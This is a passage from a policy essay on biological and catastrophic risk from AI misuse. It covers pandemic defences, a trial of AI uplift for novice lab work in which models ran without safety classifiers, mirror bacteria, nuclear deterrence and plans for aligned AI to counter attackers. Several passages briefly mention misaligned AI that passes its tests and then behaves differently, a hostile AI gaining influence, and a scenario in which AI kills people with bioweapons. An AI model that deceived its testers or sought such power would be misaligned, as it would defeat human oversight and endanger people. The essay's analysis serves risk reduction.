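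AI may help most where nobody knows what to target. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for four decades without success, so the 100-day plan could fail against a virus with similar defences. Protein-design tools have already produced molecules that bind to influenza and Covid-19 viruses, and these could lead to treatments. AI models also need data to learn from, and Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios she wants large public projects to produce it.

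The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, the international fund behind much of this work, asked for $3.5 billion for 2022–26. That would have been a small price for a working system, but public support has weakened. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes. In a January 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a scientist whose laboratory helped design Moderna's vaccine urged Congress to restore the money and the Pentagon to prioritise mRNA manufacturing for biodefence. He also co-founded a group that promotes mRNA medicine, so he has an interest in the outcome.

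After a vaccine is authorised, it still has to be made and distributed. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, although factories had made billions of doses. For a contagious virus, having factories ready to switch to a new vaccine could save more lives than running a faster trial. Those factories need funding to keep working between pandemics, perhaps for making routine vaccines.

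### Clean air and protective equipment

Clean indoor air and good masks protect people even when nobody knows which airborne pathogen is spreading. Filters remove particles from the air, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate airborne microbes. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can hurt skin and eyes, so people have to stay out of the beam. Far-UVC light, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eye, so it could shine in occupied rooms.

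These measures help most if they are working before an outbreak starts. Take the outbreak that doubles every four days, and suppose that each infected person passes the virus on after five days. Each person must then infect about 2.38 others on average. If a fraction c of infections never happen, the number of new infections after n rounds, starting from one person, is:

**new infections = (2.38 × (1 − c))ⁿ**

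A hundred days contain 20 rounds.

| Share of infections prevented | People each case infects | New infections in the round at day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 33 million |
| 20% | 1.90 | 390,000 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 32 |
| 60% | 0.95 | The outbreak dies out |

Measures that each work only moderately well can together slow a pandemic enough to allow time for a vaccine. If clean air prevented 30 per cent of infections and masks prevented 30 per cent of the rest, together they would prevent 51 per cent. This calculation assumes that both work from the first day and everywhere, including in homes, where people rarely wear masks, so actual results would be worse.

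Air filtration can be expanded with existing technology. A portable air cleaner for one room costs a few hundred dollars or less, and in 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for how much clean air a building needs to control infection. Few owners have a reason to meet it, since they pay for the equipment and electricity while the benefit goes mostly to visitors. Governments could change that through building codes, as they did for fire safety, but codes mainly affect new and renovated buildings, and most buildings last for decades.

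Far-UVC is less mature. In a 2022 British experiment, it cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 per cent. Results in ordinary buildings may be much weaker, because people also infect each other at close range and in rooms without lamps. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure. Far-UVC lamps cost several hundred dollars or more each and produce small amounts of ozone, which irritates the lungs. Regulators will want evidence on the effects of long-term exposure, which will take years to collect.

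Masks are the quickest defence to buy. In March 2020, an American official said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion high-filtration masks a severe pandemic could require. Reusable rubber respirators would make it easier to supply enough, since each can last for months with replacement filters. At about $30 apiece, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. A government could place that order this year, though workers would also need to practise wearing the respirators.

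AI speeds up clean-air defences least, since a model can plan airflow in a school but cannot install the filters. Clean air also has limits. RAND has examined scenarios designed to strain ordinary countermeasures, including one in which a pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment, and it recommends more research on possible defences. "Mirror life", a hypothetical kind of organism that natural defences might not recognise, raises a similar problem.

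### A trial of AI help for novices

How urgently defenders need these layers depends partly on how much AI already helps unskilled people. The largest public experiment on this ran between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

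The main measure was completion of three core tasks. The table also gives predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, and the results Hong and colleagues used to plan the trial.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result, core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual result, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

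AI gave no detectable advantage on the core tasks, and both groups did much worse than expected. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

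These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from that period suggested that models doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The pooled estimate is compatible with a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely, at least for a typical task. Amodei is particularly worried about people with a science or engineering degree but no training in biology. Four in five participants studied biology or another technical subject, and most of them still failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

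But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial's direct estimate of AI's effect on those tasks ranges from a 76 per cent reduction in the chance of success to a 162 per cent increase. The pooled estimate is more precise, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results.

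The trial is also weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. Participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Those models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices could not spot the errors. Newer systems that specialise in biology make fewer such errors, and AI agents can check more of their own work. Users may also get better at asking for help, since the trial's participants had only four hours of training and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

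The participants' work was in some ways easier than an attack would be, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the steps into one project. The trial also tested only novices, so it cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but did not control it. We would learn much more from repeating the trial with late-2026 models and several times as many participants than from arguing further about this one.

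### What could be ready in two, five and ten years

The table gives rough estimates for rich countries, based on the delays described above. They assume that governments make a serious effort but do not treat the problem as a wartime emergency.

| Layer | Late 2028 | Late 2031 | Late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Legal duty in some countries; most large companies screen | Legal duty in most countries that sell much DNA; first tools that predict function | Near-universal, but possibly much weaker against new designs |
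| Early detection | Pilot networks at major airports and in some cities | National networks that can find unfamiliar viruses | Wide coverage, with gaps in poor countries |
| Vaccines and treatments | About 100 days for close relatives of well-studied viruses | About 100 days for several more families; mass supply takes months longer | Fast supply for most known families; uncertain for unfamiliar ones |
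| Masks | Stockpile for essential workers | Stockpile for much of the population | The same, with regular replacement |
| Clean air | Hospitals and a few public buildings | Many schools, hospitals and transport hubs | Many large buildings; far fewer homes |

Screening and masks could be largely in place within two years, because they depend more on funding and legislation than on research. Early detection seems likely to take about five years. Vaccines for some viruses could meet the 100-day target in that time, but the capacity to supply billions of people quickly will probably take closer to ten years to build. Clean air will take longest because so many buildings need to be upgraded.

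If an open-weight model that could guide novices through an attack appeared in late 2028, the first two measures would be more or less ready. National early detection would take about three more years, and clean air in many large buildings about eight. Vulnerability would fall gradually over that time, since each partly built defence slows an outbreak or makes an attack harder. If the model appeared in 2027, almost nothing would be ready. If developers and regulators could delay it until 2032, three of the five measures might give substantial protection.

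AI could shorten some of these estimates by improving vaccine design and the software that reads sequences. It would do less to speed up the construction, trials and legislation that take most of the time. An AI system that could run factories and laboratories might change that, but it might also help attackers with physical work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends building resilience for when prevention fails, but not as an excuse to neglect preventable risks. This advice fits biology especially well because restrictions on access can start years before most of the defences are ready.

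Governments would also have to keep paying after attention fades. In 2006, California spent more than $200 million on a reserve of mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million masks. Five years later it cut the reserve's $5.8 million annual maintenance budget. When Covid-19 arrived, the mobile hospitals were gone and the state's remaining masks had expired.

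## Threats with no technical defence in sight

Vaccines, air filters and DNA screening take years to put in place, but engineers know roughly how to make them work. For a few threats nobody has a comparable plan. People then say that there is "no defence", and they can mean any of three things:

1. Physics or biology rules a defence out. No clothing could keep someone alive inside a nuclear fireball.
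2. A defence would work, but nobody can afford enough of it. A rich country could protect its people from most bombs by moving every city deep underground.
3. Nobody has invented a defence yet. There is still no vaccine against HIV, though no known law of biology forbids one.

If a defence is impossible, the window of risk stays open for as long as people can make the weapon. If one is possible but unaffordable, the window can close when the price falls or a government decides to pay. If one is possible but nobody has invented it, the window might close within a few years, or it might never close. Proving that a defence is impossible, rather than just missing, takes an argument from physics or biology, and few writers offer one.

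### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass is enough to cause a nuclear explosion.

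"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He can't keep this secret for long, because he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and some of them would work it out anyway. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and broken glass would still be everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and face execution for owning banned materials.

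Bostrom generalises from this to the hypothesis that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Three features of the present world leave it exposed. States can't reliably stop a small group from preparing an illegal act, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

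He sorts vulnerabilities into four types, two of which involve deliberate attacks. In "easy nukes" (Type 1), mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual causes it. In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), only states have the weapon, but whoever uses it first gains so much that ordinary leaders are tempted. The other two are not misuse. In Type 2b, millions of people each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of global warming, and in Type 0, a new technology destroys civilisation by accident.

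A weapon that does more harm per attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could use the year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

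The thought experiment shows only that nothing guarantees a defence against every weapon, since uranium is hard to enrich because of facts about atoms that nobody chose. It does not show that any real technology resembles easy nukes. Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or hacking. He also worried that extreme, unlikely cases make bad guides to policy. The lack of such data is a good reason to doubt that the world is moving steadily towards easy nukes, but a weaker reason to rule out a single discovery, which would not appear in any data until someone had made it.

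### Mirror life

The best current candidate for a threat without a defence is mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules and could reproduce.

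In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They also published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by shape. Proteins in our blood and cells latch onto parts of an invader that fit them, and enzymes cut it into pieces that other immune cells learn to recognise. A reversed protein may fit neither these proteins nor the enzymes. For the same reason, mirror bacteria may also evade most antibiotics and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Stanford (2024), summarising the paper, lists untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems among the risks.

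Our natural defences may be useless against mirror-image bacteria, but drugs might still work. If a drug kills an ordinary bacterium, a mirror-image version of the drug should kill that bacterium's mirror twin, because mirror-image molecules interact with each other just as the originals do. However, the mirrored drug might behave differently in the patient, whose own molecules are not reversed. The harder problem is quantity, because even if doctors can treat patients, nobody can treat every forest and wheat field. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may not be possible to deploy countermeasures at scale, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative also thinks it may be hard to produce enough of them.

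In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want governments to put prevention first and to prepare countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies".

The danger from mirror bacteria is inferred, because nobody has studied a mirror cell. *Biological risk from the mirror world* says the danger could turn out to be much smaller, or absent. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, and the mismatch that would hide it from our immune system might also make it worse at infecting us. According to Villpress, some critics add that the human body can detect mirror sugars. But most experts who looked closely have become more worried. The geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but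 later signed the warning.

The main published objection concerns limits on research rather than the organism itself. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, challenges the case for restrictions in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025). He thinks a broad moratorium on early-stage research is premature, and in MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* he calls mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, making a similar argument. Both men have a professional stake in mirror molecules, but the organisers of the warning don't want to ban those molecules. The dispute is mostly about where to draw the line between a useful molecule and a step towards a mirror cell.

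In 2024, a Think Global Health article by some of the people who signed the warning put mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away. AI has since become much better at research. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (October 2026) says that AI and synthetic biology are bringing mirror life closer.

### What governments and scientific bodies had decided by late 2026

The 2024 group asked funders not to support work on mirror life and scientists to pause it, according to the American immunologists' association, AAI (2025). Scientists writing in Think Global Health say that, as far as they know, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria has stopped. Germany's biological safety committee reviewed the technical report in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that UNESCO's bioethics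 committee called for a moratorium and that Britain's main public research funder issued guidance.

ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the World Health Organization recommended setting clear red lines around self-replicating mirror organisms without restricting useful molecules. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

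The firmest decision is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), which prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. But the rules cover only work connected with federal funding, and stopping everyone else would take new legislation, according to the policy. It also allows most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents.

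The world has a voluntary halt, a good deal of advice and one country's funding ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids states from making any biological agent as a weapon, whatever its origin, but it has no inspectors.

### Nuclear weapons after eighty-one years

The world has lived with nuclear weapons for decades without a dependable defence against them. At the peak in 1986, the superpowers had about 70,000 warheads between them. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, only nine states have them, and Bostrom writes that no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one.

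No law of physics rules out a shield against nuclear missiles. The United States keeps 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant for a few missiles from a country like North Korea, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. Suppose an interceptor works 60 per cent of the time and the defender fires four at each of 1,000 warheads. Even with those 4,000 interceptors, 0.4⁴ or 2.6 per cent of the warheads would get through, which is 26 warheads and perhaps 26 cities. The attacker can also add warheads or cheap decoys, and failures tend to share a cause, so a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all four. President Trump announced a much larger shield, Golden Dome, in 2025, but on these numbers the attacker still has the advantage. An effective shield is therefore unaffordable, though Bostrom allows that protection against nuclear weapons may not be possible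 at all.

Missile defences can also make war more likely. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, most reliably on submarines, so striking first meant being destroyed in return. Before that, American war plans had put much more emphasis on striking first in a crisis. A country with good missile defences might again be tempted to strike first, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit them. The United States left that treaty in 2002.

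Safety has therefore depended on scarce materials, inspections, treaties and fear. These have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. But 81 years without nuclear war is weak evidence that the danger is small. Even if the chance of one had been 3.6 per cent every year, the world would still have gone 81 years without one about one time in twenty. The restraints can also lapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did in February 2026.

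None of the writers on these threats claims to have proved that a defence is impossible:

| Writer | Threat | Claim about defence |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Nuclear weapons | May be impossible |
| Kalra and colleagues | Mirror life, once it exists | May be impossible |
| Parker and colleagues | Mirror life | May be unaffordable at the scale needed |
| Amodei | Engineered pandemics | Possible, but too slow and hard to organise |
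| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Many viruses | Nobody has found a cure yet |

### What people rely on instead, and whether AI weakens it

The safest response to such a threat is never to create it. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives five reasons why the halt on mirror life has held. Scientists in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money was involved, the community was small, no state had staked its position on building it first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. One of those pioneers, Kate Adamala, the lead author of the *Science* paper, had been one of four leaders of a publicly funded project to build a mirror cell.

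AI's most direct threat is that it could enlarge the small community able to build a mirror organism. Suppose each capable team has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of going ahead despite the warnings. With ten such teams, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent a year. With 1,000 teams it is 63 per cent, even though no individual team is more likely to go ahead. Kalra and colleagues suggest that people might try because they reject the evidence, think they can control the risk or believe mirror life would make a usable weapon.

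AI should weaken controls on scarce inputs less, at least for nuclear weapons, because a chatbot can provide information but not several kilograms of plutonium. A new process that made enrichment cheaper or easier to hide could undermine those controls. Bostrom says that scientists should not work on one such method, laser enrichment, and AI that speeds up research could bring others closer. Mirror life has no input that is as easy to control. The Straits Times article proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, but Kalra and colleagues describe the materials as globally available.

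Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a laboratory working on mirror cells would look much like any other. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants because they are large and use unusual equipment. Kalra and colleagues say there are few reliable early warning signs. AI could help inspectors read satellite images and customs records, but using it to watch everyone who might be dangerous is a much bigger step.

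Deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose. It is unlikely to work on what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. AI could give them the skill that most of them lack, as Amodei fears.

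Reducing the number of people who want destruction would help less than one might expect. Suppose it could take anywhere from one such person to a million to devastate civilisation, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. Halving their number prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is log 2 / log 1,000,000, or about 5 per cent. If the range covers three powers of ten instead of six, the chance is 10 per cent. Bostrom gives the same two figures for the reduction in risk from halving the group.

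AI could also weaken deterrence between states. Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenarios include a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. AI might do this by improving the analysis of ocean sensor data, but no one has shown publicly that this would work.

Shelters don't prevent an attack, but they can keep some people alive. Radiation from fallout drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, so two weeks after an explosion it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population. Shelters don't protect cities or harvests, however, and mirror bacteria, unlike fallout, would multiply outside, so people hiding from them would need sealed air and their own food supply, possibly permanently. Because AI barely affects shelters, they are the most dependable measure in this section, though also the least satisfying.

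The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to AI capabilities that give attackers an advantage. But restraint on mirror life has to last for decades, and open-weight models have lagged closed ones by months.

### Whether restraint or invention could close the window

The strongest reason to think restraint will last is that almost nobody wants mirror life. Nuclear weapons gave their owners real power, yet states have still limited them to nine countries. The Carnegie Endowment points out that mirror bacteria offer no comparable strategic advantage and, by most accounts, no substantial benefit. Giving them up before anyone has built them should therefore be easier than giving up nuclear weapons. The comparison is less reassuring about individuals, because they were kept from building nuclear weapons mostly by the difficulty of getting uranium.

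A defence could still come later, because people have rarely shown that one is impossible. People lived with smallpox for thousands of years before they had a vaccine, and by 1980 they had eradicated it. If AI greatly speeds up drug discovery and manufacturing, treatments that are now unaffordable might become cheap. Mirror-image medicines would be an obvious place to start, although work on them could also teach people how to build mirror-image organisms. A defence would have to be ready before the first release, and protecting crops and wild animals would require it on an enormous scale.

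The argument that the window never closes is that knowledge accumulates, nobody can un-invent a weapon, and restraint has to succeed every year. Bostrom wants protective technologies to come first, but he says this can't solve cases where attackers keep the advantage over defenders even after technology has matured. For those cases he sees only two general remedies: policing good enough to stop any individual who starts preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

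## Whether aligned powerful AI could suppress misuse

No existing institution could carry out either of Bostrom's remedies. Some researchers hope AI could do much of the work. Capable, aligned systems could search software for flaws, design vaccines, read satellite images and look for signs of an attack on a scale no human staff could match.

### What would have to go right

The hope depends on four steps, each of which can fail.

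| Step | What it requires | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that is very capable and aligned | Tests that still catch bad behaviour as models get cleverer | A model passes its tests and then acts differently in use |
| People who want safety run most of the computing power | Secure model weights and a lasting lead in chips | Thieves, open-weight developers or rival states catch up |
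| Defences arrive before weapons | Factories, regulators and users who keep pace with AI | AI designs a vaccine in a day, and delivery takes a year |
| Someone detects and stops the remaining attempts | Sight of laboratories and computers in every country, and authority to act | Attackers hide, or the watchers abuse their position |

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 41 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 66 per cent. Partial success would still help, since better software protects people even if nobody builds the monitoring system.

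Defenders also have to obey the law, whereas an attacker's AI can operate on any computer it can break into. A security company's AI might find a stolen pathogen design on a stranger's computer, but the company can't lawfully break in to delete it. A government could give its police the power to do so, though only inside its own borders. Lawful defenders can, however, raise money openly, hire people and ask a court or an internet provider for help.

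### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known argument that a safety-minded majority could stay in control uses an idea from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a winning strategy. The first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so the first player would win too. They can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

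*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies similar reasoning to AI. It assumes that for any strategy an AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. Suppose a hostile AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and 99 groups of people control 1 per cent each. If the assumption holds, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and together the groups should keep 99 per cent. The argument needs only that an equivalent strategy exists, so nobody has to watch the AI and imitate it. A terrorist group with an unrestricted model could take the hostile AI's place in the argument.

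Christiano lists the difficulty of alignment first among the ways the assumption could fail. If people can build very capable AI but can't get it to serve them, their 99 groups will be less effective than the hostile one. The assumption could also fail because most people care about things other than influence over the distant future, so they spend money on holidays and hospitals while a ruthless rival reinvests everything. Christiano thinks the majority would lose some of its share once, without changing how the contest works afterwards, but the loss could be large.

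The symmetry argument is exact only when the players' shares always add up to the same total, so that one side's loss is another's gain. Destruction is the exception that matters most for misuse. If an attacker releases a pathogen, for example, everyone can lose. A company can match a rival's profits by copying its investments, but a government can't protect anyone from a pathogen by making its own.

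Defenders then need enough resources to pay for protection, which may cost far more than the attack. Let protection cost k times as much as the attack it stops, and let defenders spend a fraction d of their resources on it. They can keep up as long as the attackers' share of all resources is no more than:

**d / (d + k)**

The table assumes that defenders spend 1 per cent and that the world produces about $110 trillion a year.

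| Cost of protection per $1 of attack | Largest share attackers can have | Attackers' yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% | $1.1 trillion |
| $100 | 0.01% | $11 billion |
| $1,000 | 0.001% | $1.1 billion |
| $10,000 | 0.0001% | $110 million |

On these figures, even if protection costs a thousand times as much as attack, a world that spent 1 per cent of its income on protection could hold off anyone with less than about a billion dollars a year. But governments spend far less than that, and if a vaccine takes a year to test, no amount of money can make it available on the day an outbreak starts. Most estimates put the assets of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The sect also tried to make biological weapons but failed, mainly because it lacked skill, which AI might supply.

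The threat of destruction also gives small groups influence out of proportion to their size. Suppose a group with a millionth of the world's resources can credibly threaten a 10 per cent chance of ruining everything. Everyone else would be better off handing over up to a tenth of what they own than taking that chance, but giving in would invite further threats.

Even where copying works, the majority keeps its share only if both sides grow at the same rate. Suppose defenders have 90 units of computing power and everyone else has 10. If both sides double three times, the defenders still have 90 per cent. If the defenders triple each time while the others double, because the defenders' AI speeds up its own development, they end up with 97 per cent. If open-weight models let the smaller side triple while the defenders double, the defenders fall to 73 per cent.

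### Hardening and deterrence

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, wrote in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022) that once careful developers have safe AI, they should deploy it urgently to protect the world from less careful developers' systems. He was thinking mostly of misaligned AI, but the same measures would work against human attackers. One is hardening, or using AI to find and fix weaknesses before anybody exploits them. Another is deterrence, because an attacker should expect to fail and get caught if many capable systems are watching for trouble.

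This plan is attractive because it doesn't require a monopoly on powerful AI. Careful developers only have to stay ahead long enough to repair the most important weaknesses, and their AI can be one of many. Project Glasswing was a small version of the hardening half of the plan, and it produced far more reports of weaknesses than repairs. Deterrence would still do little to stop what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

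How much people need to trust the AI depends on the job. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification whoever wrote the proof, and a vaccine has to pass the same trials whoever designed it. People could therefore use a model they don't fully trust for a lot of the work of hardening defenses. A system that disconnects networks or sends police within minutes leaves little time for checking, so it needs to be much better aligned.

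### Getting protective tools built first

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up particular uses of AI instead of trying to hold back dangerous ones. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the market will eventually supply most useful tools, but that the order in which they arrive matters. If software that predicts what a protein does had existed before the design tools that disguise toxins, the gap that Wittmann and colleagues found in DNA screening might never have opened.

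Forethought groups the promising tools by purpose. Some would help people understand what is coming, such as AI forecasters with a strong track record. Others would help rivals cooperate, such as AI inspectors that check whether a country is keeping a treaty without revealing its other secrets. A third group targets specific dangers, such as systems that screen DNA orders or spot a new virus early. This group also includes better information security, because a model that nobody can steal spreads more slowly.

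Forethought suggests four ways to bring a tool forward: collecting the data needed to train it, building software around existing models, persuading companies to give it computing power, and removing obstacles such as a bad interface or an agency that doesn't trust it. One group can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually takes wide agreement. Forethought expects this work to bring tools forward by only weeks or months if investors already want them, and perhaps by years if they are neglected. It recommends that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk move into this area now. It gives reasons for expecting these gains but no measured example.

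*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, makes a stronger case for starting early. They argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and they count new weapons of mass destruction among the problems that would arrive in quick succession. They argue that people can't leave all of these problems to a future aligned AI, because some decisions will come before such an AI exists and will be hard to reverse.

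Faster research also gives slow institutions less time to respond. If ten years' worth of new weapons arrived each year, a regulator that takes two years to write a rule would be twenty years' worth of weapons behind by the time it finished.

### Defence-first acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) rejects the version that accepts central control for the sake of safety, because the central authority often becomes the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization's long refusal to say that Covid-19 spreads through the air.

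A few months later, a group including Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published AI 2027, a scenario with one ending in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the story gives only one side the benefits of AI. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

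He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid warning to infected people by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

The arithmetic works for most diseases but only just for measles, where one case infects about 12 to 18 people in a population with no immunity. Dividing by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, so measles would die out or barely hold steady, but dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so it would keep spreading. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. The fourfold cut from cleaner air is far larger than the cut measured in the Australian care-home trial of ultraviolet lamps, although Buterin has many measures and much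 better technology in mind.

Buterin's comparison of the strongest AI with the second strongest suits a contest in which both sides must build on a huge scale. It suits terrorism much less, because a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to reach millions of buildings. He also argues that defences need not be perfect, because a good chance of failure would deter an AI that is already powerful. A human attacker with nothing to lose might try anyway. Buterin says his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks both would be slower and that it is easier to see how to resist them.

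Like Carlini and colleagues, Buterin expects the balance in software to favour defenders in the end. In a later essay (18 May 2026), which Inabinet (2026) summarises in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, he argues that AI-assisted formal verification will become one of the most important tools in computer security. He makes an exception for programs whose purpose is hard to state exactly, and for unimportant ones, where he expects companies to use AI to write more code instead of safer code.

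Defensive acceleration has attracted some money. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, interviewed Buterin and carried an advertisement for a start-up programme in the field. The programme paid 12 weeks' living expenses in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

Buterin's d/acc plan has also drawn critics from opposite sides. In a16z crypto's 2026 debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI to advance as fast as possible, discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. A forum essay, *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, raises a longer-term problem. The plan relies on inventors choosing to build protective technology and on a culture that still rewards them for it in 2200, but incentives tend to shape culture over time.

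Buterin gives more weight to AI safety researchers' objection that there may be too little time to build all these defences. As he puts their case, fifty years would be enough, but superintelligence may be only about six years away, so people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He partly agrees. He supports making AI users legally liable for the harm they cause, and he thinks a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow things down. He worries that armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster, would demand exemptions.

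### One strong guardian or many

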